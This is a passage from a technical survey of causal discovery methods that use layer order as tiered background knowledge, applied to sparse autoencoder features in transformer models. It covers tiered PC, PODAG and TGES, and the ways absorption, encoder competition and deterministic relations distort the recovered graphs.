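If in-tier edges are allowed, the direction of one edge can depend on another edge that is hard to detect. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, analyses a linear Gaussian model in which W is in an earlier tier than X and Z and has an edge to X but none to Z. X is a collider between W and Z if Z → X but not if X → Z, so the edge W → X reveals the direction of X - Z. As W → X becomes weaker, the two graphs become statistically indistinguishable but still imply different effects of X on an outcome Y. Zhao proves that a confidence interval for this effect cannot shrink with more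 data if it has to be valid for arbitrarily weak W → X.

The results also depend on causal sufficiency, the assumption that no common causes are unmeasured. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (Bang and Didelez, 2025) drops this assumption. The two-line proof still rules out any influence of a layer-6 feature on a layer-5 feature. But an edge between the two no longer shows that the layer-5 feature influences the layer-6 feature, because an unmeasured layer-4 feature may drive both. Bang and Didelez prove that adding a correct tier order to FCI, the counterpart of PC for data with unmeasured common causes, never excludes the true graph. It is still not known whether the existing orientation rules extract everything that the order implies in this setting.

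## How layer order changes the search for edges

Layer order determines which statistical tests the search for edges can skip, though it cannot show which edges exist. For features from a single forward pass, it also allows a much simpler search than PC.

An analyst can use the layer order after the search for edges or during it. In the first option, which Bang and colleagues call naive tiered PC, the analyst runs PC as usual and then points every cross-tier edge from the earlier tier to the later one. The skeleton is therefore the same one PC finds without background knowledge. Bang and colleagues recommend the second option, tiered PC, in which the order also restricts the tests used to build the skeleton. Both versions return the same tiered MPDAG given perfect knowledge of the conditional independences, but using the order early can change the result in practice because tests on real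 data are sometimes wrong.

### Leaving later features out of the conditioning sets

Like PC, tiered PC looks for a separating set for each pair of features, but it never conditions on a feature in a later tier than both members of the pair. Every non-adjacent pair still has a separating set under this restriction, because the parents of whichever feature comes later in the causal order separate the two, and those parents are in that feature's tier or an earlier one.

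Suppose A and B come from layer 5 and C from layer 6. Any path from A to B through C has two arrowheads at C, so C is a collider and blocks the path unless the test conditions on it. Conditioning on C therefore can't reveal a missing edge that the test without C would overlook.

With 20 features from each of 26 layers, a pair with one feature in layer 5 and one in layer 6 leaves 518 other features, of which only 118 are in layers 1 to 6. When PC conditions on one feature at a time, the layer order reduces the maximum number of tests for this pair from 518 to 118.

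Each skipped test also removes a chance to delete a real edge by mistake. Bang and colleagues show this with the four-variable graph that lacks only the edge A - D, where D is in the later tier. Suppose a test wrongly finds B and C independent given D. PC then deletes the real edge B - C. Tiered PC keeps it because D is in a later tier than both B and C, so it never runs that test. PC's graph allows three DAGs, all of them wrong, yet it looks more informative than the correct tiered MPDAG, which allows six.

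Tiered PC is not guaranteed to run fewer tests in every round. It tends to keep more edges, so features can have more neighbours, and later rounds can have more conditioning sets to try.

Shojaie and Chen (2024), in *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings*, study a similar modification, PC+, which also excludes variables later than both members of the pair. They point out that with only two layers, PC+ runs the same tests as PC for every edge between the layers, because no variable is later than both ends of such an edge.

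### Two regressions for a pair of layers

Regression seems like an easier way to find edges between an earlier layer with features X₁, …, Xₚ and a later layer with features Y₁, …, Y_q. The analyst predicts each Y from other features and draws an edge from every X that improves the prediction. Shojaie and Chen prove that the two obvious versions of this method find every true edge between the layers but can also add false ones.

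The first version predicts each Y from the earlier layer alone, which produces false edges when later features influence each other. If X₁ → Y₁ → Y₂ and X₁ has no direct effect on Y₂, the regression still gives an edge X₁ → Y₂ because it doesn't control for Y₁.

Adding the rest of the later layer to the predictors fixes this mistake but causes another. If X₂ → Y₂ ← Y₁, the regression for Y₁ includes Y₂, which is a collider between X₂ and Y₁. Conditioning on Y₂ makes X₂ and Y₁ dependent, so the regression gives a false edge X₂ → Y₁.

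A small linear model contains both errors. Let

Y₁ = X₁ + e₁

Y₂ = X₂ + Y₁ + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y₂ = X₂ + X₁ + e₁ + e₂, so a regression of Y₂ on the earlier layer gives X₁ a coefficient of 1, although X₁ acts on Y₂ only through Y₁. For the second error, regress Y₁ on X₁, X₂ and Y₂. These three reveal the sum e₁ + e₂ = Y₂ − X₂ − X₁, and the best guess for e₁ is half of that sum. The prediction for Y₁ is therefore

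X₁ + ½(Y₂ − X₂ − X₁) = ½X₁ − ½X₂ + ½Y₂

and X₂ has a coefficient of −½ despite having no influence on Y₁.

Both errors occur only when an edge connects two features in the later layer. Shojaie and Chen remark that without such edges, both regressions give exactly the true edges between the layers. In the example, removing Y₁ from the equation for Y₂ makes both false coefficients zero.

This is the situation in a single forward pass, so the first regression is preferable because it has fewer predictors. The Gemma SAEs described earlier have 16,384 latents per layer. Testing one edge between two full layers requires conditioning on 16,383 latents in the first regression and 32,766 in the second.

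The second regression can still serve as a check, because the two regressions should agree apart from sampling error. If they keep disagreeing as the number of prompts grows, either the regression has the wrong functional form or something else connects the later features, most likely an unmeasured common cause.

### Discovery as variable selection

The same argument works for any number of layers. If Y is a feature in layer 7, all its parents are in layers 1 to 6, and no feature in those layers is a descendant of Y. The causal Markov assumption then implies that Y is independent of all the other features in those layers once its parents are known. So in a regression of Y on every feature from layers 1 to 6, a feature that is not a parent adds nothing to the prediction. If every parent adds something, the useful predictors are exactly the parents.

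Variable selection, the search for useful predictors, has long been the standard approach when the complete causal order of the variables is known. Shojaie and Chen trace it to a 2010 paper by Shojaie and Michailidis, and add that complete orders are rarely available in practice. A forward pass effectively provides one. Because no edge connects features in the same layer, the analyst can list the features within each layer in any order.

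For 520 features in 26 layers, discovery becomes 500 separate regressions, one for each feature after layer 1, with between 20 and 500 predictors. A common method is the lasso, which chooses coefficients γ to minimise

(1/2n)‖y − Xγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁

where y holds the feature's values on n prompts and each column of X holds the values of one earlier feature. The second term is the same kind of penalty as in SAE training, and it sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The features with non-zero coefficients become the parents. No regression depends on the result of another, so an error in one does not spread to the others as it can in PC.

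Token position shortens the list of predictors further. In a single pass, a feature at layer 3 and position 2 needs only features from layers 1 and 2 at positions 1 and 2.

Regression also handles one of the ways faithfulness can fail. In the earlier example of cancelling effects, where A acts on C directly and through B, PC starts with the empty conditioning set, finds A and C uncorrelated, and deletes the real edge between them. Tiered PC and PC+ do the same, because the layer order does not exclude the empty set. Regressing C on A and B gives coefficients of −0.4 and 0.5, so both edges are kept. Such cancellation can also happen in a transformer.

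The advantage disappears if the analyst first shortens a list of many thousands of predictors by discarding those that have no correlation with the target, because this removes A before the regression begins. Large regressions also need more data than PC's tests with small conditioning sets, especially if the predictors are strongly correlated with each other.

A linear regression finds the right parents only if the relationships are roughly linear. The attention and MLP blocks between two layers are nonlinear, and so is the SAE encoder. Reducing the search to variable selection doesn't require linearity, but the analyst may need a more flexible regression.

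### When one preceding layer is enough

In the transformer equations, h(ℓ) depends on earlier layers only through h(ℓ−1), at the same token position and at the earlier positions used by attention. Suppose the layer 6 features completely determine the residual stream after layer 6 at every position up to the current one. Then layers 1 to 5 add no information about a layer 7 feature, and the regression needs one layer of predictors instead of six. The graph will have edges only between neighbouring layers, so an influence of layer 3 on layer 20 appears as a path of 17 edges.

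Because of the SAE's error term, however, a layer 5 feature may help predict a layer 7 feature even when all the layer 6 features are in the regression, because it carries information that they miss. The analyst should therefore keep all earlier layers as predictors, and should read an edge from layer 5 to layer 7 as an influence that bypasses the measured features of layer 6. It does not bypass layer 6 itself. (If the features did capture everything, layer 7 features would be exact functions of their predictors, which causes other difficulties for independence tests.)

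The shortcut also requires features of the residual stream. For features that come from block outputs, no single preceding block is enough.

### PODAG, for tiers with internal edges

An analyst who has merged several layers into one tier can't use plain regression, because one feature in the merged tier may influence another. Shojaie and Chen's algorithm for this case is PODAG. It relies on the fact that both regressions find every true edge between the layers, so an edge that is missing from either one must be false. For each later feature Y, the algorithm has three steps:

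1. Regress Y on the whole earlier layer and keep the features that help.
2. Regress Y on those features together with all the other features of the later layer. The earlier features that still help are Y's candidate parents. The later features that help form what Shojaie and Chen call the conditional Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set that, together with the earlier layer, makes all remaining features uninformative about Y.
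3. Test each candidate for independence from Y, given the other candidates and a subset of the blanket. Start with the empty subset, move on to larger ones, and delete the candidate as soon as a test finds independence.

In the linear model above, the first two steps give the right answer because each false edge appears in only one of the regressions. A false edge from X to Y can appear in both regressions only if X reaches Y through other features in the later layer, and X and Y have a common child in that layer. For example, let X → Y₁ → Y₂, and let Y₃ be a child of both X and Y₂. The false edge X → Y₂ appears in the first regression because of the path through Y₁, and in the second because of the collider Y₃. Step three removes the edge when it conditions on Y₁ alone.

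PC would have to search for separating sets among all the neighbours of X and Y₂, whereas PODAG searches only subsets of the blanket and always includes the other candidate parents. The first two steps can keep too many features, because the third removes the excess, but they must not drop a true parent. PODAG also assumes a weaker form of faithfulness than PC does. Two features joined by a true edge must be dependent given all the other earlier features, with or without some later ones, but not given every possible set.

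With more than two layers, PODAG goes through them one at a time and treats all the layers before the current one as a single earlier layer. A variant finds edges inside a layer and orients them with Meek's rules. Shojaie and Chen also allow variables with no known place in the order, such as crosscoder features that do not fit into a single tier. If the later layer has no internal edges and the features include all common causes, the blanket is empty and PODAG reduces to regression on the earlier layer.

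### How much tiers help in simulations

Four sets of simulations measure the benefit of using the order early. The fourth comes from Chen's (2022) dissertation, *Causal Structure Learning in High Dimensions*, which gives an earlier account of PODAG and PC+. All four draw random DAGs, generate data from them, and compare the estimated graph with the true one.

| Simulations | Methods | Variables | Tiers | Samples |
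|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | PC, naive tiered PC, tiered PC | 10, 20 or 40 | 1, 2 or 5 | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 |
| Larsen and colleagues | greedy search with and without tiers, tiered PC | 7 to 20 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Shojaie and Chen | PC, PC+, PODAG | 50, 100 or 150 | 2 or 5 | 500 |
| Chen | PC, PC+, PODAG | 50 or 100 | 2, 5 or 10 | 100, 200 or 500 |

Bang and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times. With more detailed tiers, tiered PC found a clearly larger share of the true edges, and the share of its reported edges that were correct fell little or not at all. The skeleton improved only because tiered PC leaves later variables out of the conditioning sets. Naive tiered PC also improved edge directions, but by much less, and by construction it could not improve the skeleton.

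The proportion of conflicting edges also fell with more detailed tiers in every setting tested. For example, suppose PC has the path A - B - C - D, and its tests indicate colliders at both B and C. The collider at B needs the arrow C → B and the collider at C needs B → C, so the algorithm marks the edge between B and C with an arrowhead at each end. This type of conflict cannot arise when no edge can lie inside a tier.

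The same paper applies the algorithm to 37 variables from the children's health study, for which the order of measurement is known but the true graph is not. Without tiers, PC found 60 edges, 16 of which contradicted the known time order. Researchers can do the same check on network features by running a discovery algorithm once without the layer order and counting the arrows that point from a later layer to an earlier one. These arrows must be wrong, and their number gives a rough idea of how unreliable the other results are.

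Larsen and colleagues tested a different kind of algorithm. Greedy equivalence search (GES) has no independence tests. It starts with an empty graph and adds, removes or reverses edges as long as the change improves a score, usually the Bayesian information criterion,

log p(D | θ̂, G) − (k/2) log n

where the first term measures how well the graph G fits the data D with its best parameters θ̂, and the second is a penalty on the number of parameters k. Their tiered version, TGES, gives a score of minus infinity to any graph with an arrow from a later tier to an earlier one.

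In 10,000 simulated datasets, TGES was better than GES on every measure, including how many true edges it found and how many of its edges were real. This is surprising, because the modified score contains information only about direction. One likely reason is that a wrong arrow often forces the search to add a wrong edge. If the true graph is A → C ← B and the search has reversed both arrows, the resulting fork implies that A and B are independent given C. That is false, so the search adds an edge between A and B to fit the data. A simpler version, which ran GES first and then removed the arrows that contradicted the tiers, was worse than plain GES at finding which variables are adjacent.

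TGES found considerably more of the true edges than tiered PC did, but a slightly smaller share of the edges it reported were real. Tiered PC was as good or better at finding the edges' directions. On Danish health data with 22 variables, a version of TGES tuned to produce 30 edges matched 10 of the 30 edges in a graph drawn by two experts. Random guessing would match about four. Tiered PC, also tuned to 30 edges, had matched 10 as well, though not the same ones.

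If a network's wiring rules out edges within a tier, the analyst does not need a greedy search over whole graphs. The score is a sum of terms, one for each feature and its parents, and any choice of parents from earlier tiers produces a graph without cycles. The analyst can therefore choose the best parents for each feature separately, which is again a variable selection problem.

Shojaie and Chen found that PODAG had a much better balance of true and false edges than PC and PC+, with a larger advantage for five layers than for two. PC+ gained little even with five layers. Separately, they used 100 random DAGs with 20 nodes to compute the smallest non-zero partial correlation that each algorithm has to distinguish from zero. It was smallest for PC, larger for PC+ and largest for PODAG, so PODAG can work with weaker statistical tests, and it also needed fewer of them. Chen reports a similar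 advantage with as few as 100 samples for 100 variables, and with non-linear relationships, for which the algorithms used regression on smooth curves and more general independence tests.

### Whether the results carry over to network features

The simulations resemble a network's features in several ways. The order is correct, there are several tiers, and Chen's smallest samples have no more observations than variables, which can also happen with SAE features even though more prompts are easy to run. But a network usually has more tiers than any of the simulations, and it has no edges within a tier. The simulated graphs do have such edges, so none of these experiments measures what an analyst gains by forbidding them.

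The biggest simulated graph has 150 variables, compared with 425,984 latents for the Gemma model. Every simulation also includes all common causes and gives each variable independent noise, but neither is usually true of SAE features from a forward pass.

None of the simulations has sparse activations either. Most of the simulated data are Gaussian, so every variable takes a different value in every sample, while an SAE latent is zero on most inputs. If two unrelated latents are each active on one input in 1,000, then among 100,000 inputs each is active about 100 times, and the expected number of inputs on which both are active is 0.1. A large dataset may therefore contain almost no information about how two features behave together, and a test designed for Gaussian data may give misleading error rates. Larsen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in the Danish data, where some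 variables are binary but the score assumes Gaussian ones. They expect a more suitable score would have improved the results.

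## What an edge within a layer could mean

Latents at the same site are not inputs to one another, so the network's wiring contains no arrows within a layer. Yet the directions within a layer seem to be the only ones left to find, because layer order directs every edge between layers.

The values of features in the same layer are far from independent. The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* examines layer 10 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents. For each latent, candidates were preselected by correlation, and a lasso regression then found which of them still helped predict it. An edge was kept only if the two latents helped predict each other. Across 30 random samples of text, 57,047 edges appeared at least twice, compared with an expected 1,981 in shuffled data, and 302 appeared in all 30.

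Edges within a layer have no direction, and whether adding one makes sense depends on why the two latents are dependent. They could be dependent for at least five reasons: an order of computation inside the layer, shared causes in earlier layers, competition inside the SAE's encoder, part-whole or logical relations between features, and causal relations between the things the text describes.

### Hidden order and shared causes

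A directed edge within a layer has a clear meaning if the "layer" contains several sites, such as the attention output and the MLP output. The finer numbering with four tiers per layer orients these edges. The MLP block could have two tiers, because its hidden neurons are computed before its output. Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no numbering can order them. A single activation vector can't be subdivided into further tiers.

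A shared cause doesn't justify an arrow between its effects. If a layer 5 feature drives two layer 6 features and is among the measured variables, conditioning on it removes the dependence between them.

Two latents of one SAE always have a common cause in the activation vector h. Latent i's pre-activation, its value before the nonlinear function, is uᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the latent's encoder direction (its row of the encoder matrix). If the entries of h have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between two pre-activations is wᵢᵀΣwⱼ. If those entries are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the encoder directions have length 1, the correlation is wᵢ·wⱼ. Two encoder directions with a dot product of 0.3 then produce a correlation of 0.3, even though the entries of h are uncorrelated.

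Overlapping directions probably explain only a small part of the edges. In the forum post, edge strength was only weakly related to the similarity of the latents' directions. Maas (2026) used a similar method in *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* and found that neither decoder similarity nor raw correlation explained the graphs well.

### Competition inside the encoder

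A Top-k SAE keeps the k latents with the largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and latents A, B and C have pre-activations of 5, 3 and 2.5. The encoder keeps A and B. If C's pre-activation rises to 3.1, B's value drops to zero even though its pre-activation is still 3.

This is a real influence, but it runs from C's pre-activation to B's final value. B's pre-activation influences C's final value in the same way. A graph can show both arrows without a cycle if it puts pre-activations in one tier and final values in a later one. A graph of final values alone would need both B → C and C → B, which form a cycle.

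Competition also makes latents slightly anti-correlated on average. If exactly k of n latents are active on every input, the total can't vary, so when one latent is on, the others must be on a little less often. If all latents are on equally often, the average correlation between their on-off states is −1/(n − 1), or about −0.00006 for 16,384 latents. The effect can be much larger for two latents that are often close to the cut-off on the same inputs. An encoder that applies a fixed threshold to each latent separately doesn't create this competition.

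Competition between latents affects what the model does only if researchers route the forward pass through the SAE. Normally, the SAE measures the network's activations without changing them.

### Intervening on two latents at the same site

Changing one latent and checking whether another at the same site responds may not reveal the direction of an edge between them, because the test can give a positive result in both directions.

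Let dᵢ be latent i's decoder direction. To increase latent i by an amount a, the researcher replaces h with h + a·dᵢ and runs the encoder again. The pre-activation of latent j then changes by

wⱼ·(h + a·dᵢ) − wⱼ·h = a(wⱼ·dᵢ)

With a = 2 and a dot product of 0.3, latent j's pre-activation rises by 0.6. If it was −0.2 before, it is now 0.4, so latent j becomes active in an encoder that zeroes only negative values.

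In the reverse experiment, adding a·dⱼ changes latent i's pre-activation by a(wᵢ·dⱼ). If a is 2 and wᵢ·dⱼ is 0.25, the change is 0.5. Together, the two experiments make each latent appear to cause the other.

Which of the two numbers is larger depends on the units of the latents, so it does not indicate the true direction. If an analyst doubles wⱼ and bⱼ and halves dⱼ, latent j's values double, but the SAE's reconstruction stays the same for every input. The two dot products become 0.6 and 0.125. Halving wⱼ and bⱼ and doubling dⱼ instead gives 0.15 and 0.5, so the larger effect is now in the opposite direction. SAE researchers often fix the units by giving every decoder direction length 1, but this is only a convention.

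Both experiments changed h, the common cause of the two latents. If the researcher overwrites latent i's value after the encoder finishes, latent j does not change. Neither latent has a direct effect on the other.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) analyse a simplified model in which each feature is read and written along the same direction f. Raising feature j by δ changes the reading of feature k by δ(fₖ·fⱼ). The dot product is the same in either order, so the matrix of effects is symmetric and cannot be used to rank the features.

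They treat these effects as interference and try to reduce them. They fine-tuned a Top-k SAE with 65,536 latents, using a penalty on overlapping decoder directions. They then inserted it after layer 13 of a 26-layer Gemma model and fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on school maths problems did not differ significantly between penalty strengths. In one example, they replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model's solution then featured Aquaman and still reached the correct answer, 624.

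Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more directions than dimensions. The Welch bound implies that 65,536 unit-length directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions must have a root-mean-square dot product of at least 0.02. Above that minimum, the size of the apparent effects depends partly on how researchers train the SAE.

### When one feature implies another

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls one feature the parent of another if the first must be active whenever the second is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "is the word *short*". This relation is logical and can hold without either feature influencing the other.

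SAEs often distort such relations. Chanin and colleagues built a toy dataset from four features with orthogonal directions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 could be active only if feature 0 was, the SAE showed what they call feature absorption. The latent for feature 0 stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both directions to the reconstruction.

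The sparsity penalty favors combining two features into one latent when they occur together. If both are present with strength 1, separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent whose direction lies halfway between the two reconstructs the input equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41.

Absorption can reverse the sign of a dependence. In the toy dataset, the on-off states of features 0 and 1 have a correlation of about 0.40. Their latents are never active together, and because one is on for 20% of inputs and the other for 5%, their correlation is about −0.11. A discovery algorithm would find an edge between either pair, but an analyst who looked only at the latents might conclude that one feature suppresses the other.

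The same thing happens in real SAEs. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where latent 1085 is active instead. Latent 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a "starts with S" classifier as latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. After the researchers removed the first-letter component from latent 1085, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word. The two latents are active on different words because training gave them different encoder weights, not because latent 1085 switches latent 6510 off during the forward pass.

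Feature splitting produces similar patterns. Chanin and colleagues found one latent in layer 0 for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". These are two cases of one broader feature, and neither causes the other. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe latents for "some of" and "all of" that are active together on phrases from "many of" to "almost all of", in changing proportions. They behave like two coordinates of a single quantity, so an arrow between them would be meaningless.

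### Can PC find parts as well as causes?

Philosophers of science use "constitution" for the relation between a whole and the parts that make it work. In 2017 Alexander Gebharter proposed using PC to find constitutive relations along with causal ones. Casini and Baumgartner set out his argument and reject it in *Constitution and Causal Roles*.

Gebharter argues that constitution and causation produce the same pattern of conditional independences, because a complete set of parts determines the whole much as a complete set of deterministic causes determines its effect. A researcher could run the PC algorithm on parts and wholes together, then use knowledge of which things are physically parts of others to label each edge as causal or constitutive. Gebharter excludes parts of parts because chains of deterministic relations violate faithfulness.

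Casini and Baumgartner reply that two levels are enough to cause problems. Their example is an amplifier with two transistors in a row. The first doubles the voltage and the second quadruples it, so an input I of 2 volts becomes 4 volts and then 16. Ignoring noise, the transistors' gains, measured in volts added, are A = 2 and B = 12, and the total gain is G = 14.

Since G = A + B exactly, the input I and the distortion S in the loudspeaker add no information about G once A and B are known. Similarly, G and B determine A, and G and A determine B. PC therefore deletes every edge linking A, B or G to I or S, even though the input affects the transistors.

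A function that cannot be inverted can still cause PC to make errors. Suppose a person votes by raising the left hand, the right hand or both, and the committee's decision depends only on whether the person voted. Once we know whether the person voted, the hands add no information about the decision, so PC removes the edges between each hand and the decision. But the two hands together determine whether the person voted, so PC also removes the edge between voting and the decision, even though the decision depends on it.

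SAE features can have this structure. Suppose a layer 6 "tennis" feature is active exactly when "tennis racket" or "tennis serve", also in layer 6, is active, and a layer 7 feature responds to tennis in general. PC deletes the edges from all three layer 6 features to the layer 7 feature. Layer order would have given those edges the right direction, but it can't restore them. A flexible regression doesn't solve the problem either, because "tennis" alone predicts the layer 7 feature just as well as the other two do together. Relations within a layer can therefore cause errors in the graph between layers, which is a more serious problem than a few undirected edges.

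Glymour's variant of PC for deterministic data, PCD, ignores independences that arise because some variables determine another's value. It still fails on the amplifier because I and G together contain all the relevant information about S without determining it, so PCD removes the edges A - S and B - S. This error can't be seen by checking PCD's output against the data, whereas PC's can, because PC leaves dependent variables unconnected.

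Casini and Baumgartner also simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations from an extended version of the amplifier. When G was the exact sum of its parts, 16.4% of PC's edges were false, compared with 1.5% when G had noise of its own. But the 16.4% figure rests on Gebharter's assumption that wholes have no causes or effects of their own. If the edges I - G and G - S count as real, it falls to 2.9%. PC kept those edges only because its statistical tests failed to detect the exact independences, so the 2.9% figure is weak support for the method.

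*The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* (2023), a peer-reviewed article, argues against Gebharter's proposal and proposes never putting a whole and its parts in the same graph. The researcher runs PC once with the whole (I, G and S) and once with its parts (I, A, B and S). A part counts as a constituent if it lies on a path from the whole's causes to its effects. In simulations, 0.4% of edges were false in the graphs with the whole and 1.4% in those with the parts. PC found the path through A in 61.5% of the datasets and the path through B in 42.5%.

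This rule seems sensible for SAE features too, so one graph could contain "tennis" and another its more specific versions. But the researcher has to know the part-whole relations in advance. These are easy to see for a transistor in an amplifier, but latents at one site have no separate locations. Real latents are also rarely exact functions of each other, partly because of absorption, so the independences will be approximate, and PC may keep or delete the affected edges depending on the sample size.

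### Learning hierarchies without calling them causes

Several recent SAE designs try to learn a hierarchy of features. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents an SAE with a built-in hierarchy for concepts such as "dog" and its instances "corgi" and "greyhound". *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains several levels of features together with the links between them.

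*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the link between parent and child latents into the encoder. A child latent keeps its value if its parent is active and becomes zero otherwise. Setting the parent to zero therefore switches off the child, while setting the child to zero does not affect the parent. The arrow from parent to child passes an interventional test, but the designers put it there. It describes a gate in the SAE and provides no evidence of a similar gate in the language model.

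Other researchers build a hierarchy from activations after training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) does this for image features, drawing edges based on how often one feature is active given another. Suppose 1,000 images activate "tennis", and 200 of those, and no others, activate "tennis racket". The probability of "tennis" given "tennis racket" is 1, but the reverse probability is 0.2, because "tennis" is active on five times as many images. Researchers in this field draw the arrow from the general feature to the specific one. The activations are equally compatible with the opposite direction, which Gebharter's approach would use if the specific features are the parts that determine the general one.

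Most of the hierarchies that Grandien and colleagues found had only two levels. Some groupings reflected the training data more than the world. For example, in features from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, swimming pools and billiard tables both came under "pool". They also describe a soft form of absorption, in which the parent and child features are both active but the parent is weaker when the child is stronger.

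Co-activation can also link unrelated features. Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The political latent would count as a child of the time latent if co-activation were the only criterion. They therefore also train their SAE so that parent and child contribute jointly to the reconstruction.

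The adaptive graph SAE of Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allows a feature to have several parents and chooses them as a set. A candidate set has to meet four conditions:

- All the parents are active on most inputs that activate the child.
- The sum of the parents' contributions to the reconstruction resembles the child's contribution.
- Adding the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents achieve.
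- The set matches the child better, by a fixed margin, than any of its subsets or any other set of the same size.

The algorithm then adds the best-scoring sets one by one and skips any that would create a cycle. If two features each qualify as the other's parent, the one with the higher score as a child becomes the child. Because the selection rule forbids cycles, their absence is not evidence of a causal order.

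In a toy dataset of 24 features, eight with no parents, eight with one and eight with two, the method recovered every parent set. Tree SAE recovered eight, and Luo and colleagues' method recovered ten. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the first method produced a graph over 30,720 latents, of which 5,421 had one parent and 1,670 had several. In a sample of these relations, 69.56% passed all three checks, which tested for stable prediction, non-redundancy and a sensible meaning. The figure was 40.63% for a graph that the researchers built after training an ordinary SAE.

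One of the learned relations has a child latent for references to appellants in lawsuits. Its three parents respond to appellate expressions, forms of the word "appeal", and names for parties in litigation. All three parents were active at 442 of the child's 484 active positions, and the child was active at 442 of the 448 positions where all three parents were. The child is therefore almost a logical "and" of its parents, and this relation is much closer to constitution than to one feature causing another.

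Shen and colleagues report causal experiments, but these measure how features affect the model's output. Deleting the leading latent for a word's first letter changed the output score by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. This is evidence that the latents are useful for control, but the experiments do not test whether changing a parent changes its child.

### Causes in the text

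An edge within a layer can still carry causal information if it describes the process that produced the text. Heavy rain causes floods, so news reports that mention one often mention the other. A language model may compute a "rain" feature and a "flood" feature in the same layer, using earlier words for both rather than computing one from the other. An arrow from rain to flood would then correctly describe the world but not the model's computation. Miller and colleagues draw a similar distinction between using SAEs to learn about data and studying how the model responds to interventions.

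Maas provides some support for this reading. The graphs for general web text and a biology corpus shared some structure, but each also had structure of its own. Since the SAEs' weights don't change between corpora, the corpus-specific edges must reflect differences in the texts. Many edges also linked features with related meanings. But the edges are undirected, and two topics can often occur together without one causing the other.

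To orient such edges, an analyst needs the usual assumptions of causal discovery, applied to the text. The measured concepts must include their common causes, such as genre or topic, and the latents must track the concepts accurately. Absorption is a particular problem because it can make a concept seem absent from texts that contain it. The arrows in Causal Concept Graphs, which connect concepts within one layer, would need the same support to count as claims about the world.

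Researchers can test such claims on artificial text. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses sentences generated from a grammar, each with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. The researchers can set how strongly these concepts correlate and check whether SAE features still separate them. A similar grammar could make sentiment depend on domain. Researchers would then know that the correct arrow runs from domain to sentiment, and could check whether an algorithm finds it from one layer's features.

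If an edge is meant to show causation between the things a text describes, layer order doesn't help orient it and can reverse it. Suppose a "flood" feature activates at layer 3 in response to a single word, but a "rain" feature activates only at layer 9 because it depends on several clues. Layer order then permits only flood → rain, which is correct for influence inside the network but backwards for the weather. An analyst who wants to learn about what the text describes should therefore leave out layer order, even for features from different layers. Token position is not a safe replacement, because writers often mention an effect before its cause.

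## Where independence tests fail although the order is right

For influence inside the network, layer order gives every edge between layers its correct direction, but it can't correct a graph that has the wrong edges. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) splits faithfulness into two parts. Adjacency-faithfulness requires any two variables joined by an edge to be dependent given every set of other variables. Orientation-faithfulness requires the independences to show which triples with non-adjacent ends are colliders. When no edge can lie inside a layer, orientation-faithfulness isn't needed. PC still needs adjacency-faithfulness, because it deletes an edge after a single finding of independence.

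*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) includes cancelling paths, deterministic relations and XOR relations among the violations of adjacency-faithfulness. In an XOR relation, a feature g is active when exactly one of two earlier features is active. If the earlier features are independent and each is active on half of the prompts, g is active on half of the prompts whether or not the first feature is active, and the same holds for the second. PC therefore finds g independent of each of them and deletes both edges in its first round. This is much less of a problem with sparse features. If each earlier feature is active on 1% of prompts, g is active on 99% of the prompts where the first feature is active and on 1% of the others. The problem is worst with hand-written templates that use two options equally often.

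### Copies and fixed functions

If the forward pass has no randomness, the complete state of one layer determines every later feature. Suppose the measured features of layer 5 captured that complete state. For any given values of those features, a layer 6 feature x and a layer 7 feature y could each have only one value. Given layer 5, x and y would then have no variation left to test, so they would count as independent even if x affects y.

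A single feature can have the same effect. Let f be a layer 5 feature that the residual stream carries unchanged to layer 6, where an SAE reads it as f2, and let f2 drive a layer 7 feature g. Two independences hold:

- g is independent of f given f2, because f influences g only through f2.
- g appears independent of f2 given f, because f2 can't vary once f is known.

PC deletes f - g because of the first and f2 - g because of the second. It makes no difference which test comes first, because the edge f - f2 survives and PC can still condition on either feature when it tests the other against g. In the finished graph, g has no edges. Tiered PC makes the same mistake, because f and f2 both come from earlier layers than g, so the layer order excludes neither test.

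The second feature can be any fixed function of the first, not just an exact copy. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, work through the chain X → Y → Z where Y is such a function of X, and PC again deletes both edges to Z. A layer 6 feature that only indicates whether f is above some threshold would therefore be enough to make PC delete both edges.

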